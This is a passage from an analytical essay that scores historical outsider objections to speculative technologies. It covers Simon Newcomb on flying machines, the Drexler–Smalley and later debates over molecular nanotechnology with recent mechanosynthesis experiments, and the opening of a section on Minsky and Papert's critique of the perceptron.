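# How outsider feasibility objections to speculative technologies fared

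## What the objections claim, and how to score them

An outsider objection is a claim that a technology is infeasible, made by an expert in a neighbouring field who does not work on the technology. Astronomers and naval engineers made such objections to aircraft around 1900. Chemists later made them about machines that would assemble products molecule by molecule, engineers about fusion power, and philosophers and mathematicians about artificial intelligence. Some of these critics were right, some were badly wrong, and a few of the disputes remain unresolved as of December 2026.

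The people who decide whether to fund or prepare for a technology usually cannot check the technical case themselves. Outside experts seem like the natural people to ask, because they know the relevant science and have no project to defend. But because they are outside the project, they may not know the design well.

"Outsider" is a matter of degree. The closest outsiders belong to a rival school, such as the researchers who wanted to build AI out of logical rules. They knew a great deal about the learning machines they criticised, and competed with the people building them. A critic from an adjacent discipline, such as a chemist judging a proposed molecular machine, knows the underlying science but not necessarily the engineering. A potential customer, such as an electricity company looking at fusion, may know little plasma physics but still know better than any physicist what a power station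 has to do. A former insider once worked on the technology and has turned against it. All four count as outsiders here, though they are likely to be right about different things.

### Five stages of feasibility

"It will never work" can mean several things, and much of the confusion in these disputes comes from running them together. Five separate claims are worth keeping apart:

1. Physically possible: the device is consistent with the laws of nature.
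2. Shown once in a laboratory: someone has produced the effect, however briefly and at whatever cost.
3. Works reliably as a machine: it does its job again and again.
4. Affordable: buyers would choose it over what they already have.
5. Ready by a stated date.

A single demonstration proves that a technology is physically possible, but not that it is reliable or affordable. A sound proof of physical impossibility would end the discussion at every stage, while a sound objection about cost doesn't show that the technology is physically impossible. A date has to be attached to one of the other four items on the list. Nobody can score "flight within ten years" until the forecaster says whether a short hop would count or only a passenger service.

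### Verdicts and scoring rules

An objection gets one of four verdicts at the stage it addressed. It is upheld if later events or analysis showed it was correct. It is upheld in part if it held for some of the designs or uses it covered and failed for others. It is refuted if somebody has since done what the critic ruled out, or has proved that it can be done. Otherwise it is open. Decades without success are not enough to uphold a claim that something is impossible, but they can uphold a claim that it would not arrive by a given year.

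A scorer should quote each objection in the critic's own words, including any exceptions the critic allowed, and read it as of its date, because an objection about the materials of 1901 does not cover those of 1950. The scorer should also judge it only at the stage it addressed, so a critic who said that a machine would never make money is not proved wrong when the machine runs. Advocates' promises should be quoted, dated and assigned to a stage in the same way. It also helps to judge the reasoning separately from the conclusion, since critics are sometimes right for a bad reason.

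### A worked example: Simon Newcomb on flying machines

Simon Newcomb (1835–1909) was among the most eminent American scientists of his day. He directed the office that produced the US Navy's astronomical tables and taught mathematics and astronomy at Johns Hopkins University. He knew mechanics thoroughly but did not build flying machines, so he counts as a critic from an adjacent discipline. He often appears in lists of famous wrong predictions. Because those lists leave out the critics who were right, his case can illustrate how to score an objection but can't show how often such objections are right.

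The best-known line attributed to Newcomb, which calls heavier-than-air flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", is probably not his. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* notes that people always repeat it without a source. His signed articles are more careful and much more useful. He made his main argument in the magazine piece *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). He returned to it in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, about two weeks after a piloted machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, dropped into the Potomac River on launch. A revised version of that essay closes his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science* (1906).

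The main argument is about size. If one flying machine has every dimension double that of another built to the same design, it weighs eight times as much, because volume grows as the cube of length. Its wings have only four times the surface, because area grows as the square, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice the weight. Newcomb imagined an inventor whose first machine fits in a watch-case and can carry a button around the room. Each doubling in size halves the wing area per unit of weight, until the machine cannot lift itself, and he doubted that any version could lift a person. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the *Independent* article, repeats the button example, so he was making the argument by 1903. In 1901 he had already concluded that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's work that "will carry nothing heavier than an insect".

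The geometry is correct. What Newcomb left out was speed. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its tilt to the airflow. For the doubled machine, L must rise eightfold while S rises fourfold. The missing factor of two has to come from v², so v must rise by the square root of two, about 1.4. A machine that flew at 20 miles an hour needs about 28 when its builder doubles it. Even a hundredfold enlargement needs only ten times the speed.

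The omission is strange because Newcomb knew the principle. Earlier in the same 1906 essay, he explained that a slightly tilted flat plane can bear any required weight if it moves fast enough, and he estimated that a plane ten feet square would need to move at no more than a few hundred feet a second to carry a man. A few pages later, he did the scaling as if speed were fixed. The people building machines kept speed in mind. In *The Langley Aerodrome*, Langley retold an observer's story of a large bird that had to run 20 yards before it could leave the ground, and he treated getting up speed before launch as a central problem in his own design.

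Part of the objection survives the correction. At the same tilt, air resistance grows in proportion to weight, and power is resistance multiplied by speed. The doubled machine therefore needs about 11 times the power (8 × 1.4). If its engine also weighs eight times as much, it must deliver 1.4 times as much power per pound. Newcomb expected a doubled steam engine to give less than eight times the power, so he was right that size makes the job harder. But his objection now sets a measurable requirement for the engine instead of proving the machine impossible.

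Newcomb aimed his strongest argument at a part of the problem that builders at the time considered more or less solved. In a lecture in September 1901, the month of Newcomb's first article, Wilbur Wright told engineers that men already knew how to make wings that would lift and engines light enough to drive them. *The Wright Brothers* quotes him as saying that the inability to balance and steer remained, and that "all other difficulties are of minor importance". Newcomb's essays hardly mention balance in the air.

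Newcomb's second argument was that since speed alone holds the machine up, a pilot who slows down begins to fall, and any engine failure "would be necessarily fatal". A steamship with a broken engine floats until help comes. The Wrights' own flights are the best evidence against this argument. Fred Kelly, their authorised biographer, reports in *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown* that their flights of 1905 typically ended when a bearing overheated or the fuel ran out. An aeroplane without power glides, and the pilot gives up height to keep flying speed until it lands. The speeds were also lower than Newcomb feared. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in just over 38 minutes, which is about 55 feet a second. The Wrights' wings had roughly five times the area of Newcomb's ten-foot square, and a larger wing can carry the same load at a lower speed.

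### The exceptions Newcomb allowed

In 1901 Newcomb left open whether people would ever fly, but said that a machine to carry even one man required "some new metal or some new force". He specified that a sheet of the metal 20 metres square and a millimetre thick should weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. That sheet would have a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, so aluminium would roughly meet the weight limit. The stiffness was impossible, but the Wrights didn't need such a sheet. They got stiffness from the structure, which had two wings, one above the other, joined by struts and wires.

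Newcomb also limited his scaling law. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could escape it by changing the design instead of enlarging it, in effect by combining many small machines. Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true" and said that his law covered only machines built to the same design at every size. This was a large concession, because nobody was proposing to build a flying machine by enlarging a toy.

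Petrol engines were a known form of machinery well before the 1903 article, so they don't count as the new force he had asked for, even though he wrote only of "electricity or steam". A March 1904 survey of aeronautics by the engineer Octave Chanute, which Today in Science History reproduces, describes how Alberto Santos-Dumont won a prize in 1901 with an airship that had a gasoline motor. After Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York, *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911), in *Scientific American*, made the same point against Newcomb, that Atwood's machine had needed no new force and no new material.

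Newcomb's wording hardened between his 1903 article and his 1906 book, after the Wrights had flown 24 miles. In his most sweeping sentence, which Today in Science History traces to the book, he wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces can make a practicable machine for long flights, and that the demonstration is as complete as any in physics. The passages it quotes from the article are milder. In one, Newcomb wrote that the twentieth century was "quite likely" to reveal forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird; in the book this became "not impossible". He seems not to have known about the Wrights' flights, and hardly anyone did. The city editor of one newspaper in Dayton, the Wrights' home town, later told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it." Kelly puts part of the blame on articles like Newcomb's, which had persuaded editors that reports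 of flight must be false.

By 1908 Newcomb accepted that flight was practicable and had shifted his objection to its usefulness. *The Limits of Flight* (1908), the Dominion newspaper's account of his new article, reports his argument that aircraft would never compete with the steamship, the railway or the mail-coach, and that their useful roles would be "few and unimportant".

### Scoring Newcomb

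| Stage | Newcomb's claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | None against: he granted that enough speed would lift any weight | – | Nothing to score |
| Shown once | With known metals and forces, the first flyer would carry at most an insect (1901) | The Wrights carried a man in December 1903, for up to 852 feet | Refuted |
| Works reliably | Known means could not give a practicable machine for long flights (1906); any breakdown would be fatal (1901) | 24 miles in 1905; St. Louis to New York in 1911; pilots landed without power | Refuted |
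| Affordable | Aircraft could not compete with rail and steamship (1901, 1908) | Airlines took over long-distance passenger travel and much of the mail; ships kept the bulk freight | Upheld in part |
| Ready by a date | None | – | Nothing to score |

The verdict on reliability took longest to become clear. *Scientific American*'s *50, 100 & 150 Years Ago* reports that a Wright aeroplane crashed in September 1908, killing Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge and badly injuring Orville Wright. A cautious observer that year could reasonably have called the question open. On cost, Newcomb was right about cargo, and he shrewdly remarked that loading and unloading make up much of the price of moving goods. He was far off on passengers, expecting that even with a new metal a flying machine would carry only its owner. *The Langley‐Newcomb brouhaha over the flying machine* (Carter and Carter, 2005) notes that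 the Airbus A380 can seat 840 people and weighs 550,000 kilograms at takeoff.

The advocates' claims have mixed results on the same test. Langley had promised to build a piloted machine with government money, and Carter and Carter report that Newcomb thought the attempt doomed because the necessary technology did not exist. Langley's second trial failed on 8 December 1903, so his promise failed at the demonstration stage and Newcomb's forecast about that machine was correct. But the Wrights' flight nine days later refuted Newcomb's reason for the forecast. Wilbur Wright's 1901 claim that balance and steering were the last serious obstacle to flight held up well at the same stage.

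Readers can assess an outsider objection by asking six questions in this order. Did the critics address the actual design? What does their proof assume? Does the objection apply to one method or to every method? Would the technology work and, separately, would anyone buy it? Which measurement would settle the dispute? How much weight do the critic and the record of past critics deserve? The same questions apply to objections about what AI can do and how soon.

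## Did the critics address the actual design? The case of molecular nanotechnology

A critic of a machine that does not yet exist has to choose which description of it to criticise. There may be an early book for the public, a later engineering text, and journalists' and novelists' versions of both. A critic can get the physics right and still not refute the proposal, because the part they rule out isn't in it. The first step in assessing an outsider objection is therefore to check whether the advocates' most developed design includes the thing the critic says cannot work.

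Molecular nanotechnology is the idea of building products by machine a few atoms at a time. Its most famous critic attacked a component that its main advocate had not proposed, but other critics came closer to addressing the actual design. In 2025 and 2026 experimenters tested some of the chemistry that the two sides had argued about for decades.

### Drexler's proposal

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and the chemist chooses ingredients and conditions that make the wanted reaction the most likely. In 1981 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed controlling directly where molecules react. *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, summarises the proposal as a device that would position molecules with atomic precision so that they reacted only at chosen sites. Making chemical bonds by mechanically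 moving reactive molecules into position is called mechanosynthesis.

In the popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler named the device the "assembler". In a passage quoted by the blog Nanobot (2005), Drexler wrote that assemblers would bond atoms together "in virtually any stable pattern, adding a few at a time". They would also be able to copy themselves. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 1.6 million years to build a one-gram object. Useful production would therefore take an enormous number of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them was to have assemblers build more. The ability to replicate also alarmed people, including Drexler, who warned in the book that replicating assemblers threatened life on Earth.

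The engineering version is *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis. The process it describes runs roughly like this:

1. Selective pumps let raw-material molecules into a sealed chamber and keep out water, oxygen and anything else that might react with the machinery.
2. A tool picks up a reactive fragment. The fragment is part of a larger "handle" structure, so the machine can move it without gripping individual atoms.
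3. A positioning device brings the tool to the chosen site on the workpiece, where a new bond forms. The device then twists or pulls until the fragment comes away from the tool.
4. Conveyors carry the finished part to bigger positioning devices, which join it to other parts. Further stages build larger parts, and the last ones assemble products big enough to see, including more factories.

*It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, an advocate's article in MIT Technology Review, describes a positioning arm about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) long, with a few million atoms and roughly 100 moving parts.

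The 1992 design therefore differs from the picture most people took from the 1986 book. Its machinery sits in a fixed factory, and none of it moves around copying itself. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, argued that desktop factories were better than microscopic self-replicating machines. A critic writing in 2001 could attack either version, but only the 1992 book had enough engineering detail for a critic to test on technical grounds.

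### Smalley's fat and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of molecules made purely of carbon. He knew the chemistry of small carbon structures very well but did not work on assemblers, so he was a critic from an adjacent discipline. He also had a stake in the debate, because he was a leading promoter of a national nanotechnology programme in the United States and thought that frightening speculation could weaken public support for it.

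Smalley published his objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in the September 2001 *Scientific American*. The subtitle's "simple answer" to the question of how soon Drexler's robots would arrive was "never". In the long excerpts that Finney (2001) posted to a mailing list, Smalley argued that the electrons binding an atom respond to the exact position of every atom nearby, so a robot that inserts a new atom must also control its neighbours. He supposed that the robot would need a separate manipulator arm for each of them. But the reaction takes place in a region about one nanometre across, and the arms are themselves made of atoms, so their fingers are too fat to all fit. The fingers are also too sticky, because their atoms will cling to the atom being moved, and the robot will often be unable to release it in the right spot. Smalley called both problems fundamental and concluded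 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

He had been less absolute a few years earlier. In a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he estimated that 10 to 20 atoms take part in a typical reaction. Each can move in three directions, which gives up to 60 motions to control. He said a bare robot finger could not do that, but with a catalyst or an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction) at its tip, "then I think you can do it". This comes close to conceding the principle, since *Nanosystems* describes more or less the same thing, a chemically designed tip on a positioning arm.

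### The 2003 exchange

Drexler answered with an open letter, which the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters. Baum (2003) introduced the letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Drexler's opening letter accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in living cells that build proteins), neither have nor need such fingers. His proposal had always been to position reactive molecules and let them react, not to hold each atom separately. In the version on the Foresight Institute's website, Drexler supported this with a list of his technical papers going back to 1981. He also called for an independent scientific review and quoted Smalley's earlier remark that scientists who declare things impossible are "probably wrong".

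Smalley apologised for any offence and took the letter as agreement that a finger-type assembler would never work. He argued that larger building blocks make the problem worse, since each one brings more atoms to control. He also asked where an assembler that used enzymes would get them, and how it would pick the right one, hold it, and notice when it was damaged. He wrote that enzymes work in water, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and that living things have never produced a crystal of silicon, or steel, or aluminium. If Drexler had in mind a water-free chemistry as selective as an enzyme's, Smalley wanted to hear about it, because it had "eluded us for centuries".

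In reply, Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, as a solvent and random motion do in a flask. Groups of atoms placed next to the reaction site could reproduce the useful effects of a solvent. As for the 60 motions, the atoms in two reacting molecules stay bonded to their neighbours throughout, so nothing else has to hold them. Most unwanted reactions would never begin, because the wrong molecules would never meet. If an arrangement still gave the wrong product, the engineer could change the positions, the reactants or the surrounding atoms, or choose a different product. Drexler expected that well-chosen reactants would allow a million operations a second, as reliable as the switching in a computer.

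Smalley's letter closing the exchange contains his best argument. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will certainly cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". A reaction follows a path through a space of many dimensions, and an arm that moves in only a few directions cannot steer it along that path. When Drexler advised choosing other conditions or products, he assumed that enough good choices existed. Smalley had seen no convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably was anything but "a very, very short list". He then returned to enzymes and their need for a liquid.

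### Which objections hit the design

The fingers objection applies to a machine with a separate manipulator for every atom. Such a machine would fail, as Drexler agreed, but *Nanosystems* does not contain one. Drexler's popular writing deserves some of the blame for the confusion, since "virtually any stable pattern" and atoms added "a few at a time" suggest a robot picking up atoms. But *Nanosystems* had been in print for nine years when Smalley wrote his article.

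The water objection also failed to address Drexler's design. Drexler had mentioned enzymes to show that precise chemistry is possible without fingers, and Smalley treated them as part of the design. The comparison was risky because it raised the question of what would replace the water, but in his second letter Drexler answered that question in principle.

The "short list" objection addressed the actual design. The scheme depends on finding many reactions that motion alone can start and steer, and in 2003 nobody had shown that even a few existed. Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist whose work involves moving single atoms and molecules, later divided Smalley's arguments in much the same way. In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said that Smalley had raised some important criticisms but had "misunderstood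 key aspects of mechanosynthesis".

An objection that misses the actual design can sometimes be revised to address it. In comments on the blog Soft Machines in 2005, Moriarty offered what he called an alternative take on fat fingers. He argued that even a tip rounded to a radius of one nanometre would be too bulky to reach the site in some of the reactions that *Nanosystems* describes. This version doesn't assume extra arms that the design lacks, and a designer has to answer it separately for each reaction.

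### Jones on heat, surfaces and friction

Richard Jones, a British polymer physicist, went through the 1992 design part by part on his blog, Soft Machines. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, posted around the end of 2005, he listed the places where he thought the design was vulnerable and gave a research question for each.

One concerned heat. At room temperature every part of a molecular machine jitters. For a part held by a spring of stiffness k, the typical size of the jitter is

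σ = √(k_B × T / k)

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would wobble by about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. Jones accepted that an arm could be stiff enough to aim at a single atom, as Drexler had calculated. He doubted that this was sufficient. A working machine has many moving parts whose mountings wobble too, and the available simulations had pinned the structures to fixed points.

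Another objection concerned surfaces. The gears and bearings in *Nanosystems* are so small that a large share of their atoms lie on the outside. Atoms on a clean surface often rearrange themselves into a pattern that simple modelling does not predict, and experimenters had found small diamond clusters coated with something like graphite. Jones also expected trouble from friction, since small machines have a lot of surface for their volume. Where he could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. The motor was designed only in outline. The sealed chamber needed pumps that admitted one kind of molecule and kept out water and oxygen almost perfectly. But the biological pumps that advocates cited as a precedent are flexible and let some of the wrong molecules through.

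In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the most active advocates, answered a later article by Jones point by point and called several of his problems "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They wrote that most nanometre-sized diamonds do not turn to graphite if other atoms cap their surfaces properly, and that experimenters had already seen extremely low friction between surfaces whose atomic patterns do not match. A reply in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen on the outside, which can melt at 270 °C and recrystallise without becoming graphite.

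These replies show that the problems have solutions in favourable cases, but not that one machine can have all the favourable properties at once, which was Jones's question. Jones said in the comments that he would recommend rejecting a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but spending $2 million on the preliminary studies. The advocates took the list seriously too. The Nanofactory Collaboration, Freitas and Merkle's research group, says its own list of technical challenges incorporates the concerns of Jones and Moriarty.

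### The 2006 review

The independent review that Drexler had asked for came in 2006, when the US National Research Council published *Molecular Self-Assembly*. Congress had told the council to judge whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as they do when a crystal grows, so the question as written was not about Drexler's machines, but the committee chose to consider them as well.

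The committee did not find the proposal impossible. It said Drexler's arguments used accepted science and compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on space rockets, which described machines nobody could yet build. It saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom. The committee also undercut Smalley's claim about water by noting that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment.

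But the committee found Drexler's case hard to evaluate because experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. Someone can calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to make it. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such factories might reach, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. This seems to me the right reading of the evidence in 2006, and it left the question of feasibility open.

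### Moriarty and the trouble with diamond

Moriarty made the most specific criticisms. Freitas had published a scheme for building diamond structures with the very fine tip that a scanning probe microscope uses to image a surface. Moriarty responded with an eight-page letter to Chris Phoenix, and the correspondence grew to 56 pages. He pointed out that nobody had performed even the simplest step, pulling one hydrogen atom off a diamond surface mechanically. In a later comment in Soft Machines' *Debating Radical Nanotechnology*, he called the tip the main obstacle. Each deposition uses up the tip's reactive end, so the experimenter must restore it before the next one.

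He also predicted that a limited number of mechanosynthesis steps would prove possible on a few well-chosen surfaces, naming diamond and silicon, each coated with hydrogen. He did not expect an assembler that could handle the whole periodic table, because very few materials combine strong directional bonds with atoms that stay where the machine puts them. According to another commenter on Soft Machines, he doubted that within five years anyone would remove a hydrogen atom, deposit carbon in its place and repeat the process several times.

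Moriarty then won funding to try the experiments himself. When IEEE Spectrum reported on his progress, the diamond work was going badly and the silicon work somewhat better.

### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

Moriarty had thought the experiment was at least five years away, and it took about twenty. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, carried it out on hydrogen-coated silicon, one of the two surfaces he had named.

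The company used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a flat sample and measures the small electric current that crosses the gap. The usual difficulty is that nobody knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a reversed arrangement. The probe ends in a clean, flat silicon face tens of nanometres across, and this face is the workpiece. Tall molecules standing on the sample below replace the sharp tip. Each molecule serves both as a microscope tip that images the workpiece and as a chemical tool that changes it.

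The tool molecule is an adamantane cage with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three legs fix it to the sample, and a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine points upward. The operator removes the iodine with a voltage, which leaves a highly reactive carbon atom at the top. The operator then sets the voltage to zero and moves the probe closer in small steps, so that only mechanical motion drives the reaction. In the first experiments, the tool pulled a single chosen hydrogen atom off the workpiece in 27 of 28 trials. The experiments took place in an ultra-high vacuum at 4.4 kelvin, a few degrees above absolute zero.

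In May 2026 the company reported adding material to a workpiece (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The team first used a voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms from the workpiece, leaving two reactive silicon atoms side by side. They then brought up an activated tool until its carbon pair bonded to the silicon, and pulled back until the bond between the carbon and the tool's germanium broke. They imaged the result with a fresh tool molecule nearby, which could also carry out the next step. The team built an X-shaped pattern of nine carbon pairs, and made four-carbon chains by adding second pairs on top of the first. The structures stayed intact for days or longer.

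In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) describe the same tool on silicon without the hydrogen coating, and a redesigned tool for removing silicon atoms. The redesigned tool has shorter legs and carbon in place of germanium.

| Operation | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
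| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool, 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned tool, 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

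The bare-silicon result is the nearest thing to a direct test of Smalley's closing letter. The operators pushed two reactive objects together along a straight line and got the kind of reaction they wanted little more than half the time. Often the tool tore out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon behind. Even the successes varied, because the carbon pair could settle in different positions. Smalley was roughly right about what happens when an arm simply pushes molecules together, but Drexler was right about the remedy, which was to change the surroundings or the reactant. Coating the silicon with hydrogen and exposing only two atoms raised the rate to 93%, and redesigning the tool made silicon removal the only outcome that anyone observed.

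Stickiness was a real constraint, but one a designer can work with. Whether the tool lets go depends on which bond breaks first as it pulls away. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond to the tool was very slightly stronger than the bond to the workpiece, yet in practice the bond to the tool nearly always broke. Calculation alone would not have settled which bond would break, which supports the National Research Council's insistence on experiments.

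The company also avoided Moriarty's stumbling block, the need to restore a used tip. The sample carries many tool molecules, and the operator uses each one once before moving on to the next.

These results still come from one company. All the authors, including Freitas and Merkle, work or have worked for CBN Nano Technologies, which hopes to sell the technology and has filed patents on parts of it. The underlying data are proprietary, though the company will consider requests from academics. The Canadian government paid for part of the work.

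The experiments also do not address most of Jones's list. They involve no molecular gears, bearings, motors or pumps. Thermal jitter at 4 kelvin is about nine times smaller than at room temperature, and even at 77 kelvin it is about half as large. The only operations so far are removing hydrogen, placing carbon pairs, lengthening them and removing silicon, all on one material.

### How errors build up

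A success rate of 93% sounds high, but a product needs many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n steps all succeed is

P = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 93% of the time, nine steps all succeed about 52% of the time, so a pattern of nine pairs is readily achievable. A hundred steps all succeed about 0.07% of the time, or once in roughly 1,400 attempts. To build a hundred-step structure without a flaw half the time, each step would have to work 99.3% of the time. Meeting the same standard over a million steps would require an error rate below one in a million. A positioning arm of a few million atoms would need more steps than that, even if each step added two atoms.

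The perfect scores for silicon removal don't show that anyone is close to this. After 163 successes in 163 trials, the true success rate could still be as low as about 98.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a hundred steps would all succeed only about 16% of the time. A few hundred trials are too few to demonstrate an error rate of one in a million.

The calculation assumes that one failure ruins the product. The National Research Council's committee made the same point about self-assembly in 2006 and noted that real factories avoid the problem by sorting out bad parts and correcting mistakes. Drexler's design likewise relies on spare parts and tolerance of failures. If an operator can inspect every step and undo a mistake, a 93% success rate only adds some time. The CBN teams inspect every step, because their tool is also a microscope. In one case Blue and colleagues found a stray silicon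 atom on the surface and removed it, which they call a preliminary form of error correction. It is not yet clear how many kinds of mistake can be repaired this way, or whether a machine could inspect its work at anything near a million operations a second.

### Scoring the objections

| Objection | Stage | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and sticky fingers make it impossible to place atoms precisely (Smalley, 2001) | Shown once | A single tool places carbon pairs at chosen sites | Refuted |
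| Precise chemistry needs an enzyme-like tool in a liquid (Smalley, 2003) | Shown once | The reactions work in a vacuum | Refuted |
| Pushing molecules together mostly gives the wrong reaction (Smalley, 2003) | Shown once | 54% success on bare silicon, 84–97% at prepared sites | Upheld in part |
| The list of reliable reactions will be very short (Smalley, 2003) | Works reliably | A few operations on one material | Open |
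| Self-replicating mechanical assemblers are impossible (Smalley, 2001) | Physically possible | Nobody has built one or proved that it cannot exist | Open |
| Heat, unstable surfaces and friction may defeat the machinery (Jones, 2005) | Works reliably | Nobody has built the machinery | Open |
| No assembler will handle every element (Moriarty, 2005) | Physically possible | Nobody has built one for even a single material | Open |
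| No repeated cycle of hydrogen removal and carbon placement within five years (Moriarty, 2005) | Ready by a date | First reported in 2026 | Upheld |
| Claims of a very short timeline are not credible (Jones, 2005) | Ready by a date | No factory exists | Upheld |

None of these critics made a claim about cost that is precise enough to score.

The advocates did best on their narrowest claim. Drexler said that positioning reactive molecules would be enough to control where they bond, and he was right for single operations. No one has yet demonstrated an assembler or a factory, a rate of a million operations a second, or the ability, claimed in 1986, to bond atoms in "virtually any stable pattern." The advocates did badly on dates. A commenter on Soft Machines reported in 2005 that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix helped to run, thought a diamond nanofactory possible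 as soon as 2010 and certain by 2025. Most of the field worked on other things. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose notebook page *Nanotechnology* (1995) began as an enthusiast's summary, added in July 2026 that even people inspired by Drexler had ended up working on wetter and more chemical technologies than the rigid machines he had imagined.

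## What does the proof assume? The case of the perceptron

Drexler could answer Smalley by pointing to a different design. A mathematical proof seems to leave less room for a reply, but it covers only machines that satisfy its assumptions. Anyone assessing a proof therefore has to check whether those assumptions hold for the machine in question and for those its builders plan to try next.

The best-known case concerns the perceptron, an early learning machine that adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, proved that one family of these machines cannot do some simple-looking tasks. The theorems are correct, but many readers thought the proof also covered the book's guess about more complicated networks, which was wrong.

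### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, published his first important papers on the perceptron in 1958. His group built a version called the Mark 1, which Olazaran (1991) describes in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with the people involved. The machine filled a room and had a "retina" of 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 square. Each of its 512 association units received signals from up to 40 sensors through fixed connections, which the builders wired at random. Eight response units gave the answer. Only the connections between association and response units could change, and each of these was an electrical dial turned by a motor.

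A response unit fires when

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ

where each v is 1 if that incoming signal is on and 0 if it is off, each w is the weight of the connection, and θ is the threshold. To train the unit, the operator presents a pattern, compares the output o with the correct answer t (each 0 or 1), and changes every weight by

Δwᵢ = η × (t − o) × vᵢ

where η is a small positive number. A correct answer changes nothing. Suppose a unit with a threshold of 1 has two weights, 0.2 and 0.6, and ought to fire when both inputs are on. The sum is only 0.8, so it doesn't. With η at 0.25 the rule raises both weights, the sum becomes 1.3, and the unit now fires.

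Rosenblatt's convergence theorem of 1960 showed that if some setting of the weights solves a task, the perceptron's learning procedure will find a solution after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky later admitted that he had not believed this at first. The theorem's large assumption is that such a setting exists, and it doesn't identify which tasks have one.

The publicity was less careful. In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, announced the project in Washington. An IBM computer simulating a perceptron judged whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It also reported Rosenblatt's predictions that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their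 names, and that instant speech translation was one difficult step beyond that. He later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". In his 1962 book he listed fifteen unsolved problems and said that almost no one had made progress on separating a figure from its background.

### Critics from a rival school

Minsky and Seymour Papert worked at MIT on symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence with programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. They were the closest kind of outsider, members of a rival school in the same young field. Minsky was also something of a former insider. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a university course text, notes that he built SNARC, one of the first neural network machines, in 1951. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), an essay published long after the dispute, Papert recalled that he and Minsky first met at a conference where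 they presented overlapping papers on perceptron-like machines.

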